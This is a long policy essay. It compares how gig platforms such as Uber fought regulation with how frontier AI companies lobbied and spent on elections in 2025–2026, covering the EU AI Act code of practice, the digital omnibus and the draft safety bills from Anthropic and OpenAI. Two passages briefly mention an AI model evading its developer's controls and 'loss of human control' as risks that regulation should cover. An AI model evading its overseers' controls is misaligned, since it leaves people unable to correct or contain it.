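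Much larger spenders had the same experience. Only 3 percent of the $345.1 million spent by SLF PAC, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, backed winners, compared with all of the $281.5 million spent by its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, according to *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026). Elon Musk gave more than $400 million in the midterms, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that his candidate in Texas lost.

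Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought about AI because they carried no party labels. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures. This shows that voters opposed having data centers nearby, but not that they wanted AI companies to publish safety frameworks.

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future could claim to have done well by its own measure, because it had defined success as building a group of allies and most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election went to safe seats.

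### What the results cannot show

Curi found that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, so a candidate's defeat is weak evidence of whether voters agreed with the sponsor's views on regulation. No one can know for certain whether the South Carolina result would have been different without the $4 million. The side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 two-candidate races that PaidForPolitics counted, but donors prefer likely winners, so the spending may reflect a candidate's chances as much as improve them.

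Deterrence is even harder to measure. Election results don't show whether a legislator dropped her AI bill after reading about the $8 million spent against Bores. Lists of bills and sponsors might, but they show no general retreat. In the year after Leading the Future began, California, New York and Illinois all enacted safety laws for frontier developers, and the preemption bill in Congress became stricter. Lawmakers might have done more without the threat of election spending. New York's governor insisted on weakening the RAISE Act four months after the network started, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in California a year before the network existed.

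Some politicians weren't deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, and won in June.

Public First may have reduced the fear by promising that no official who backs AI safeguards "will stand alone." Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians," one that sponsors of AI rules would be attacked and the other that they would be defended. Crypto's critics had no comparable defender, whereas sponsors of AI bills can now expect help as well as attacks. More than twice as much was spent supporting Bores as attacking him, though he still lost.

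White thinks Brown's victory has weakened the threat from Fairshake too, since its influence depended on legislators' fear. That is probably right for now. But Brown won in a very good year for Democrats, and a senator who expects a close race in an ordinary year may still not want $64 million spent against her. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, and its four main donors could easily replace what it spent.

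### Platform firms and state legislators

Platform firms also gave to state legislators, but direct contributions could not have been their main means of influence. Many states limit what a company may give a candidate, and some ban corporate contributions. In 2020, California's limit for a legislative candidate was $4,700 per election. If Uber had given the maximum to all 120 legislators for both a primary and a general election, it would have spent about $1.1 million, less than 2 percent of the $58.4 million it put into Proposition 22.

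A gift of that size may help a lobbyist get a meeting, but it is too small to intimidate anyone. Platform firms spent large sums on a ballot measure, where contributions had no limit and they could appeal to their own customers. The AI networks could not make a similar appeal, which may be why their advertisements were about other issues.

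## Influence after a law is passed

After a legislature passes a law, officials still have to decide what its vaguer terms mean, write the technical standards it relies on, set the dates when its duties begin, and enforce it. Each of these steps gives companies that opposed the law another chance to weaken it. The press covers these steps less closely than elections, so they are nearer to what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

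The European Union's Platform Work Directive, passed in 2024, deals with the employment status of gig workers. A directive binds the 27 member states to a result, but each state has to write its own law to achieve it, so platform firms could lobby 27 governments after it passed. The AI Act, also passed in 2024, regulates AI systems and the models behind them. Most of it applies to companies directly, so AI companies mostly had to persuade officials in Brussels.

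### Contentious compliance

Uber often obeyed a rule and fought it at the same time. Valdez (2023), in *The politics of Uber*, calls this "contentious compliance", in which a company adapts to a rule only as far as it must to stay in a market, while contesting it as aggressively as it can. She compared New York, Madrid and Berlin, which had very different rules for hired cars other than taxis when Uber arrived.

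Uber brought UberPop, its service with unlicensed drivers, to Madrid in September 2014, and a court blocked the app that December. Uber returned in March 2016 with licensed drivers. Its head for southern Europe admitted that copying the American model had been a mistake, but called the Spanish system obsolete and said Uber wanted to change the law. The company went to court against the cap of one license for every 30 taxis. By 2018 it had 3,541 cars in the city, more than one for every five taxis. The government responded by turning the cap from a decree into a law, which was harder to challenge.

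Berlin's rules were stricter. German courts banned UberPop in 2014 and 2015, and Uber returned in 2016 through taxi companies and a licensed limousine service. The limousines had to go back to their base after every trip, so Uber lost much of its advantage in speed. Uber's chief executive called the requirement "senseless" and lobbied against it, and some drivers ignored it, but it remained in force.

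New York did not limit the number of for-hire cars, so Uber could enter legally in 2011 and grow quickly. After Uber failed to stop a cap in 2018, it rushed to register drivers before the cap took effect and looked for a loophole that would let it add cars in poorly served neighborhoods. It also restricted how many drivers could log in at once, which lowered its costs under the city's new pay rule.

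Valdez argues that a platform firm's power comes from how many people depend on its service, and that strict rules at the start keep this number small. Her three cities are too few to establish this, and New York doesn't fit the argument well, because Uber had the most power there and yet New York was the first large American city to cap its cars. She responds that many drivers depended on Uber by then, and the city could point to how badly they were doing.

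Her account of how Uber behaved is better supported than her theory of its power. It also explains why Uber's threats to leave had little effect in Spain and Germany. Uber left both countries when courts banned its services, but it wanted to be a global company and had returned to both by 2016.

### The presumption of employment

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021. As the European Commission explained at the time, the law would presume that a platform was an employer if it met at least two criteria on a list. Computer Weekly's *EC proposes new directive to improve gig economy work conditions* gives all five:

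- The platform sets or limits pay.
- It has rules about appearance, such as wearing a uniform.
- It supervises the work, including electronically.
- It restricts workers' freedom to organize their own work.
- It restricts their ability to build up their own clients or work for others.

A worker who claims to be an employee normally has to prove it, often without knowing how the algorithm that manages her works. Oxford Law Blogs' *Shutting Down Uber?* explains that the proposed European presumption would have required the platform to prove that she was self-employed. The presumption would have left each country's definition of an employee unchanged. California's ABC test also puts the burden of proof on the company, but it applies from the outset, whereas the European presumption had to be triggered first.

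Governments and the European Parliament argued about the trigger for more than two years.

| Version | What triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, December 2021 | Two of five criteria |
| Member states' position, June 2023 | Three of seven criteria |
| Deal with the Parliament, December 2023 (blocked) | Two of five criteria |
| Final directive, 2024 | Facts indicating direction and control under national law |

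If an app sets a driver's fares and tracks her driving, but lets her choose her hours and work for competitors, the platform meets two criteria. The Commission's version would therefore have presumed that she was an employee, but the member states' version of June 2023 would not have. Under the final directive, whether she is presumed to be an employee depends on how her country defines direction and control.

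### What the lobbying records show

The Commission's own minutes, collected in Observatoire des Multinationales' *Uber Files 2*, record much of the lobbying. The Left, a group in the European Parliament that wanted a strong directive, paid for the study but played no part in producing the minutes. The Commission's employment department estimated that it had probably held more than 100 meetings with platforms' representatives by September 2021. Uber met the department at least five times in five months. A summary of the same research by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, also titled *Uber Files 2*, adds that Uber's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from 50,000 euros in 2013 to at least 700,000 in 2021.

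The heads of Uber and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, each told the employment commissioner that reclassifying workers would eliminate half the jobs. Uber's chief executive gave investors a very different account of the same law in December 2021, saying the company could stay profitable even if it had to employ its drivers. Both statements could be true, since Uber might make money with half as many drivers.

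Deliveroo's chief executive told the commissioner that couriers earned more than people in many other sectors. A month later the company conceded to other officials that couriers' average income was hard to estimate. The platforms also paid for a study which found that couriers preferred flexible work to employment. A Commission document questioned the study's independence and quality.

The Commission proposed the presumption anyway. Observatoire des Multinationales acknowledges that the platforms failed to persuade it, partly because unions and groups of drivers and couriers were lobbying too. The companies then turned to the Parliament and the member states. In September 2021 Bolt had shown officials a voluntary code of conduct that several platforms had written. In June 2022 a group of members of the Parliament, including Miriam Lexmann of Slovakia, filed an amendment that referred to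 the code. This is documented influence on an amendment, though not on the final law.

The member states were more receptive. Twelve of them opposed the December 2023 deal, and in February 2024 France, Germany, Estonia and Greece blocked a weaker one, according to Eunews (2024). Bolt wanted the decision postponed until after that year's European elections, as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complained in its *Open letter to Bolt on Platform Work Directive*. Estonia and Greece changed sides in March, and the directive passed. According to Fortune (2024), it left the most important decisions to member states.

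BusinessEurope, an employers' group that Uber advises, had asked the Commission for much the same thing in March 2020. But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because governments have their own reasons to keep control of labor law. Some of the directive's supporters also wanted to delete the criteria. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Doth the Platform Protest Too Much?*, the Parliament and the legal scholar Eva Kocher thought that the list might create loopholes and that the presumption should cover every platform. The test that replaced the list, which each country sets for itself, is closer to BusinessEurope's request than to theirs, but nobody has published a document that connects that request to the new test.

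Social Europe defends the final text, arguing that no government may now require a worker to meet three or four criteria, because the directive requires the presumption to make reclassification easier. It adds that the platforms fought this text too. But the presumption does not cover tax, social security or criminal proceedings, according to the law firm Ogletree. A courier could be treated as an employee in a dispute over holiday pay, while the authorities would still have to prove her status to collect social security contributions from the platform.

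The companies had less success on algorithmic management. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the rules on automated management that concern personal data protect self-employed workers as well as employees. A driver who loses her claim to be an employee can therefore still demand that a person review an automated decision to suspend her.

### The deadline of December 2, 2026

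Member states had two years to write the directive into national law, and only four finished on time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) takes this count from the news site EUobserver. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed the same countries except Lithuania. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive.

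Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On September 25, Germany's upper house asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026). The Czech draft should take effect in January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). France was still drafting, and its labor minister had said in advance that it would be late. Estonia, which had helped block the law in 2024, was among the first to implement it.

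In March, ETUC (2026) accused platforms of trying to "dilute, delay or distort" the directive as countries put it into law. The companies plausibly wanted this, but late implementation is poor evidence that they succeeded. Governments often miss such deadlines without industry pressure. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany 34 million euros for being late with a directive protecting whistleblowers, and it has fined Spain, Belgium and Ireland over a directive on parental and carers' leave. Showing that platforms caused a delay would require something like the 2021 minutes for each national labor ministry.

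Whatever its cause, the delay helps the platforms. The court fines governments, so platforms lose nothing when a country is late. Until the national law exists, workers must generally prove their status under the old rules. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Commission estimate that misclassification costs public budgets up to 4 billion euros a year in uncollected taxes and contributions.

A country can meet the deadline and still adopt a law that achieves little. Fairwork, a research project on gig workers' conditions, warns in its *Response to EU Directive on Platform Work* that the directive leaves enforcement almost entirely to member states, and that platforms have ignored national rules that carried no effective penalty. Social Europe found that even Spain's earlier rider law at first brought mostly cosmetic changes at one delivery company.

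### Lobbying over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements. A general-purpose model, like the one behind ChatGPT, has many uses, so legislators had to decide how to divide responsibility between its developer and the businesses that build products with it.

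In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023. That month the European Parliament adopted a text that did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Time found that the text included several changes OpenAI had proposed.

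The paper is good evidence of influence because it shows what OpenAI asked for before the text changed. It cannot show how much OpenAI contributed to the change, since Google and Microsoft had also argued that the duties should fall mainly on the businesses using a model. The Parliament also gave developers duties of their own. Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days.

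In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a leaked paper that codes of conduct, initially without penalties, should govern the most general AI models. Mistral, a young French AI company advised by the former digital minister Cédric O, opposed binding rules. The French government also had its own reasons to protect a national champion, so its position doesn't prove that Mistral dictated it. The proposal failed, and the final act made the duties for these models binding.

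Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than a certain amount of computation, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

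### The code of practice

The act states these duties in a few paragraphs and does not specify what a good risk assessment contains or how often a company must repeat it. A code of practice fills in such details, and a company can show that it obeys the act by following the code. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission's AI Office, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

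Later drafts weakened or removed some duties. The second draft made large-scale illegal discrimination one of the risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks that a developer might consider. Under the final code, developers should look for risks to fundamental rights, but the only four dangers that all of them must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The final code also dropped the third draft's provision that companies make reasonable efforts to check data that others had collected from the web.

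Companies did not get everything they wanted. Google objected in early 2025 to outside testing of models, but the final code still requires it, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified tester.

Developers' access to the drafting process is better documented than their effect on the code. In April 2025, the German watchdog LobbyControl and a partner group complained that model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The US government also wrote to the Commission that month to oppose the code. But the drafters had a reason to consult developers separately, since only developers would have to carry out the code, and no published documents link a particular company to the change on discrimination. Copyright holders and civil society groups also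 lobbied, with less success.

By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Meta's refusal to sign the code did not break any law, because the code is voluntary. Meta must still obey the act and show by other means that it complies, and the Commission has said that companies outside the code may face more requests for information. Google's approach was closer to contentious compliance. When it announced that it would sign, it warned that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe by delaying approvals or exposing trade secrets.

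### The digital omnibus

On July 3, 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They argued that its rules were unclear and overlapped with others, and that businesses needed time to apply them without falling behind foreign competitors. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. In November the Commission proposed delaying part of the act, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

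The Commission said the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that many countries had not yet named authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, a hospital or a bank might spend heavily on compliance and then find it had done the wrong things. The Commission also wanted to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that the omnibus and related changes to other digital laws would save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029.

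Member states gave the omnibus final approval on June 29, 2026. It became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cooley, and took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The table gives the main dates, based on the trade association Leaseurope for high-risk systems and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) for labeling.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
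|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
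| Ban on AI for explicit deepfakes | None | December 2, 2026 |

Frontier AI companies gained less from the omnibus than its reputation suggests. The duties most concerned with catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose models, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office took up its full enforcement role on the original date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus extended this role. The delay mainly benefits businesses that make or use high-risk systems, though some frontier companies sell such systems too. People assessed by these systems for a job or a loan must wait up to 16 months longer for the act's protections.

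The companies' letter put documented pressure on the Commission, which reversed its position within five months. But the companies did not get the two-year delay they had also requested for general-purpose models, and the missing standards were a problem with or without the letter. The standards committees include many experts from industry, which gives companies a say in how strict the rules become and how soon they are ready. There is no good public evidence that companies deliberately slowed the work.

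The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. Finishing the standards early would have brought the rules into force early. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. These are easier for businesses to plan around, but companies will now get the full delay even if the standards are ready long before it ends.

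## How well the platform record predicts what AI companies do

If frontier AI companies respond to regulation as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash did, they will probably ask a higher level of government to override strict rules, offer a weaker rule in place of the one they fear, threaten to leave, act together, sue when they lose, and get their customers to complain. The table compares these predictions with events in 2025 and 2026.

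| Prediction | What AI companies did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seek preemption | OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for national rules to replace state ones. Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium, but a federal bill it drafted in 2026 would override some state laws. | Borne out |
| Offer a weaker substitute | OpenAI's first child-safety initiative largely copied a law already in force. In 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept the European code in place of its own rules. | Borne out |
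| Threaten to leave | No frontier company is known to have threatened to leave an American state over a safety law. OpenAI's threat to leave Europe dates from 2023 and lasted days. | Not borne out |
| Act as a bloc | Anthropic and OpenAI's president financed opposing election networks. Meta refused to sign the European code that its main rivals signed. | Not borne out |
| Fight in court after losing | xAI sued over laws in California and Colorado. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not join it. | Partly borne out |
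| Mobilize customers | There is no good public evidence of an in-app campaign against a safety bill. | Not borne out |

The predictions about preemption and weaker substitutes came true, but they are the least specific to platforms. A bank or a carmaker facing 50 rulebooks would also prefer a single lenient one. AI companies have hardly used the methods that set Uber apart, such as the in-app campaign and the threat to shut down a city's service. So far, the platform record has added little to what Stigler's general theory predicts.

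It may be too early to say where the platform record fails to predict what AI companies do, though. Uber and Lyft threatened to leave California when a judge was about to make their drivers employees, and no AI safety law has yet imposed a comparable burden on a frontier company. A law that delayed a new model for months, or made its developer pay for a catastrophe, would be a fairer test.

### Why some predictions failed

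Classifying drivers as employees would have cost each platform firm roughly in proportion to the work its drivers did, so all of them had the same reason to fight it. AI safety rules affect companies less evenly. Liability particularly worried Meta, which releases models that anyone can modify, while Anthropic has built its reputation on supporting safety rules and would damage that reputation by fighting them. But the companies are less divided than the election spending suggests, since trade associations lobbied to weaken both SB 53 and Adam's Law.

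The harm also differs. A driver who waits 20 minutes without pay can calculate what she lost, and a union can bargain over it. The worst harms that AI safety laws address have not happened, nobody knows how likely they are, and they would fall mostly on people who had never dealt with the company. Uber could make a deal with the Drivers Union in Washington because the union spoke for the people affected, but nobody can sign a deal for the future victims of an engineered virus. AI companies therefore face a weaker opponent in negotiations, but they also have nobody with whom they can settle the matter permanently.

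Public opinion explains why AI companies haven't used in-app campaigns to rally their users, as Uber did. Uber's passengers wanted more cars, whereas most Americans were wary of AI. If an AI company asked its users to write in its defense, they might criticize it instead. Supporting some regulation is a safer way for it to improve its image.

The federal government is a customer of AI companies as well as their regulator. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the National Security Agency was using an advanced model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The government was also arranging for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to review models, less than a year after removing the word "safety" from the center's name. Officials who see AI as a strategic asset have a reason to regulate its makers less strictly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured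 Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains security by dropping safety oversight to win the race for AI. A company that can appeal to this belief has less need to threaten to leave.

A government that buys from a company can punish it in ways that no city could punish Uber. In 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute that raised questions about the military's use of AI. Anthropic fought the government in court, though not over a safety law, and a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

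### Influence through expertise

City councils could understand a taxi ride without Uber's help, but officials who want to judge an AI model's dangers need specialists and access to the model, and the developers have most of both. Several researchers have therefore looked for influence that begins before companies lobby for votes.

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10.

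Most experts feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Fewer worried about strict rules that would keep out competitors, and most did not think the industry had already captured American policy. Some of the counts may be too high because the first author showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. The interviews took place before any American state had a safety law for frontier developers, so they are now mainly useful as history.

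*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), a conceptual analysis with no sample, explains one way agenda-setting could work. AI developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and they describe these tests as rigorous. But when legislators propose binding rules, the developers reply that the science of testing is too young. Anthropic told California in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Governments and companies then pay for more research on testing while compliance stays voluntary.

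The developers' two claims are compatible, since a test can be useful to engineers but too unreliable to justify a fine. But a company that makes both claims should accept binding rules as the tests improve. By late 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory testing, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

Senators heard much of the industry's case at six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes about 15 hours of testimony and finds three recurring ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies' success serves the national interest. By one of the paper's counts, ten of sixteen witnesses represented industry, though the paper also gives a total of 21 witnesses.

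Some senators repeated the industry's hopes without its caveats. Sam Altman said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." Leach's evidence that senators took their ideas from the witnesses is weaker elsewhere. The paper quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the genie is out of the bottle and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing and the executive at the third.

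A common worry is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short submissions and mass mailings from a set of 13,698 comments, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

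Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other kind of organization. A business comment of average length typically cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them.

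Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But their business category includes every company that commented, not just AI developers, and they did not measure whether agencies followed anyone's advice. A company whose staff can meet officials in person also has little need to cite sources in its written comments.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) identified 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms, according to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council. The most common included shaping the terms of public debate and breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The count shows how often companies tried to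 gain influence, which doesn't by itself prove capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

### Two theories of what the companies want

People who distrust the AI companies disagree about what the companies want from regulation. According to the weakening theory, companies try to remove or soften rules that would cost them money. According to the barrier theory, the leading companies want strict rules because these would burden their rivals more.

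Most of the record up to 2025 fits the weakening theory. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 although it covered only a narrow class of models. SB 53 then lost its audit requirement and most of its maximum fine in response to opposition. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition," though it adds that large companies have often exploited existing rules.

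*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues for the barrier theory. In Dickinson's account, new technologies alarm the public, legislators respond with special rules, and regulators who lack expertise ask the largest companies to help write them, so the rules tend to protect those companies. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of negligence, contract and fraud, which judges adapt case by case. That is a reasonable way to deal with a defective product, but courts usually act only after someone has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

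The barrier theory depends on who has to comply. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Because of their revenue thresholds, the state safety laws do little to keep out startups. A limit on how fast companies may build stronger models would instead affect the few companies competing to build the strongest ones.

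### The proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments to work with the industry on the pace of development. He also asked the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned in its headline that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

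A month later Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

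An evaluator might find that a model gives real help to anyone making a virus, but have no evidence that anyone is about to use it. Because the draft says "imminent", the government might then have to let the release go ahead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was.

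Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had asked to see the company's policy framework as a bill, and that its newer ideas about pacing were not ready for legal text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that Amodei said on December 7 that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

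OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, asked AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit (Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Brockman was also one of the main donors to Leading the Future, which wants light regulation.

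Amodei published a plan for legislation on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as "chilly." Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture." Congress had not adopted any of it, so at most it was an attempt at capture. The accusation can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture, citing Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later financed Leading the Future.

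Sacks's suspicion is still worth taking seriously, and some people who want stronger regulation partly share it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei asked for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei's fears are genuine, Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants AI regulated, but not on terms set by Anthropic and OpenAI.

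The companies give similar reasons for wanting common rules. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully people build it. He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He also believes a leading company can raise its rivals' standards by example, but admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. OpenAI argues that a company holding back on its own loses ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

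### Telling sincere support from strategy

Knowing a company's motive helps predict whether it will still support its proposal once legislators start writing the details, though the motive does not determine whether the proposal is good.

A company's request for a common rule is weak evidence of its motive. Suppose a two-month delay costs a company $2 billion in lost business if its rivals carry on, and almost nothing if they wait too. A company that fears its own models would want a rule binding everyone, and so would a company that only wants a break without losing its lead.

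The design of the rule is more informative. A company with a three-month lead can be caught if it has to stop at a fixed limit for six months, but it keeps its lead if every company must wait 90 days between models. OpenAI's proposal looks more like the fixed limit and Amodei's more like the wait, so each may suit its sponsor if Karpf is right that Anthropic leads. But both proposals are too vague for anyone to be sure. OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be, and Amodei wants the government to have the power to block risky training, which could be used against Anthropic first.

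The choice of measure also matters because it determines which company reaches a limit first. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He may well be right, but it would be more telling if a company argued for a measure that put its own models closest to the limit.

Restraint that a company adopts alone is better evidence of sincerity if the company loses something by it. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. That figure measures the safety benefit, however, and a delay can hurt a company even if it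 does little for anyone else.

A company's support for regulation would also be more convincing if it lasted several years, including a period when a specific bill was close to passing or a rival was ahead. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. Its executives may have changed their minds again since then, as the models became more dangerous.

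Private documents are the most revealing evidence, as the Uber Files showed. Anthropic's leaked draft is the closest equivalent so far. It was weaker than what Amodei was publicly asking for, as the weakening theory would predict. But it was also consistent with Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company asked California to limit enforcement before harm occurred, so it may reflect a long-held preference more than a sudden retreat.

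The FRONTIER Act offers a test of whether AI companies want binding limits, and the test does not depend on leaks. A company that wants them could endorse the commerce secretary's proposed power to suspend a dangerous model, and oppose attempts to narrow that power, even when its own next model is the most likely to be suspended.

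## Platform rules that survived industry opposition

New York City has limited the number of for-hire cars since August 2018 and has set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers since February 2019. In 2021 Spain passed a law presuming that food-delivery riders are employees. Platform firms sued over these rules, worked around them or left the market, but all three were still in force in late 2026.

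### New York's vehicle cap

Uber had defeated Mayor Bill de Blasio's first attempt at a cap in 2015. The economist James Parrott, who helped design the pay standard, believes de Blasio avoided another fight until after his re-election in 2017, according to Oversharing's *James Parrott tells the inside story of the first-ever pay floor*. Meanwhile, many drivers began complaining to the city about low pay. They had joined Uber when bonuses were generous, but their earnings fell as Uber kept adding drivers. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents taxi and app drivers, wanted a moratorium on new vehicles, and the city council adopted one in August 2018.

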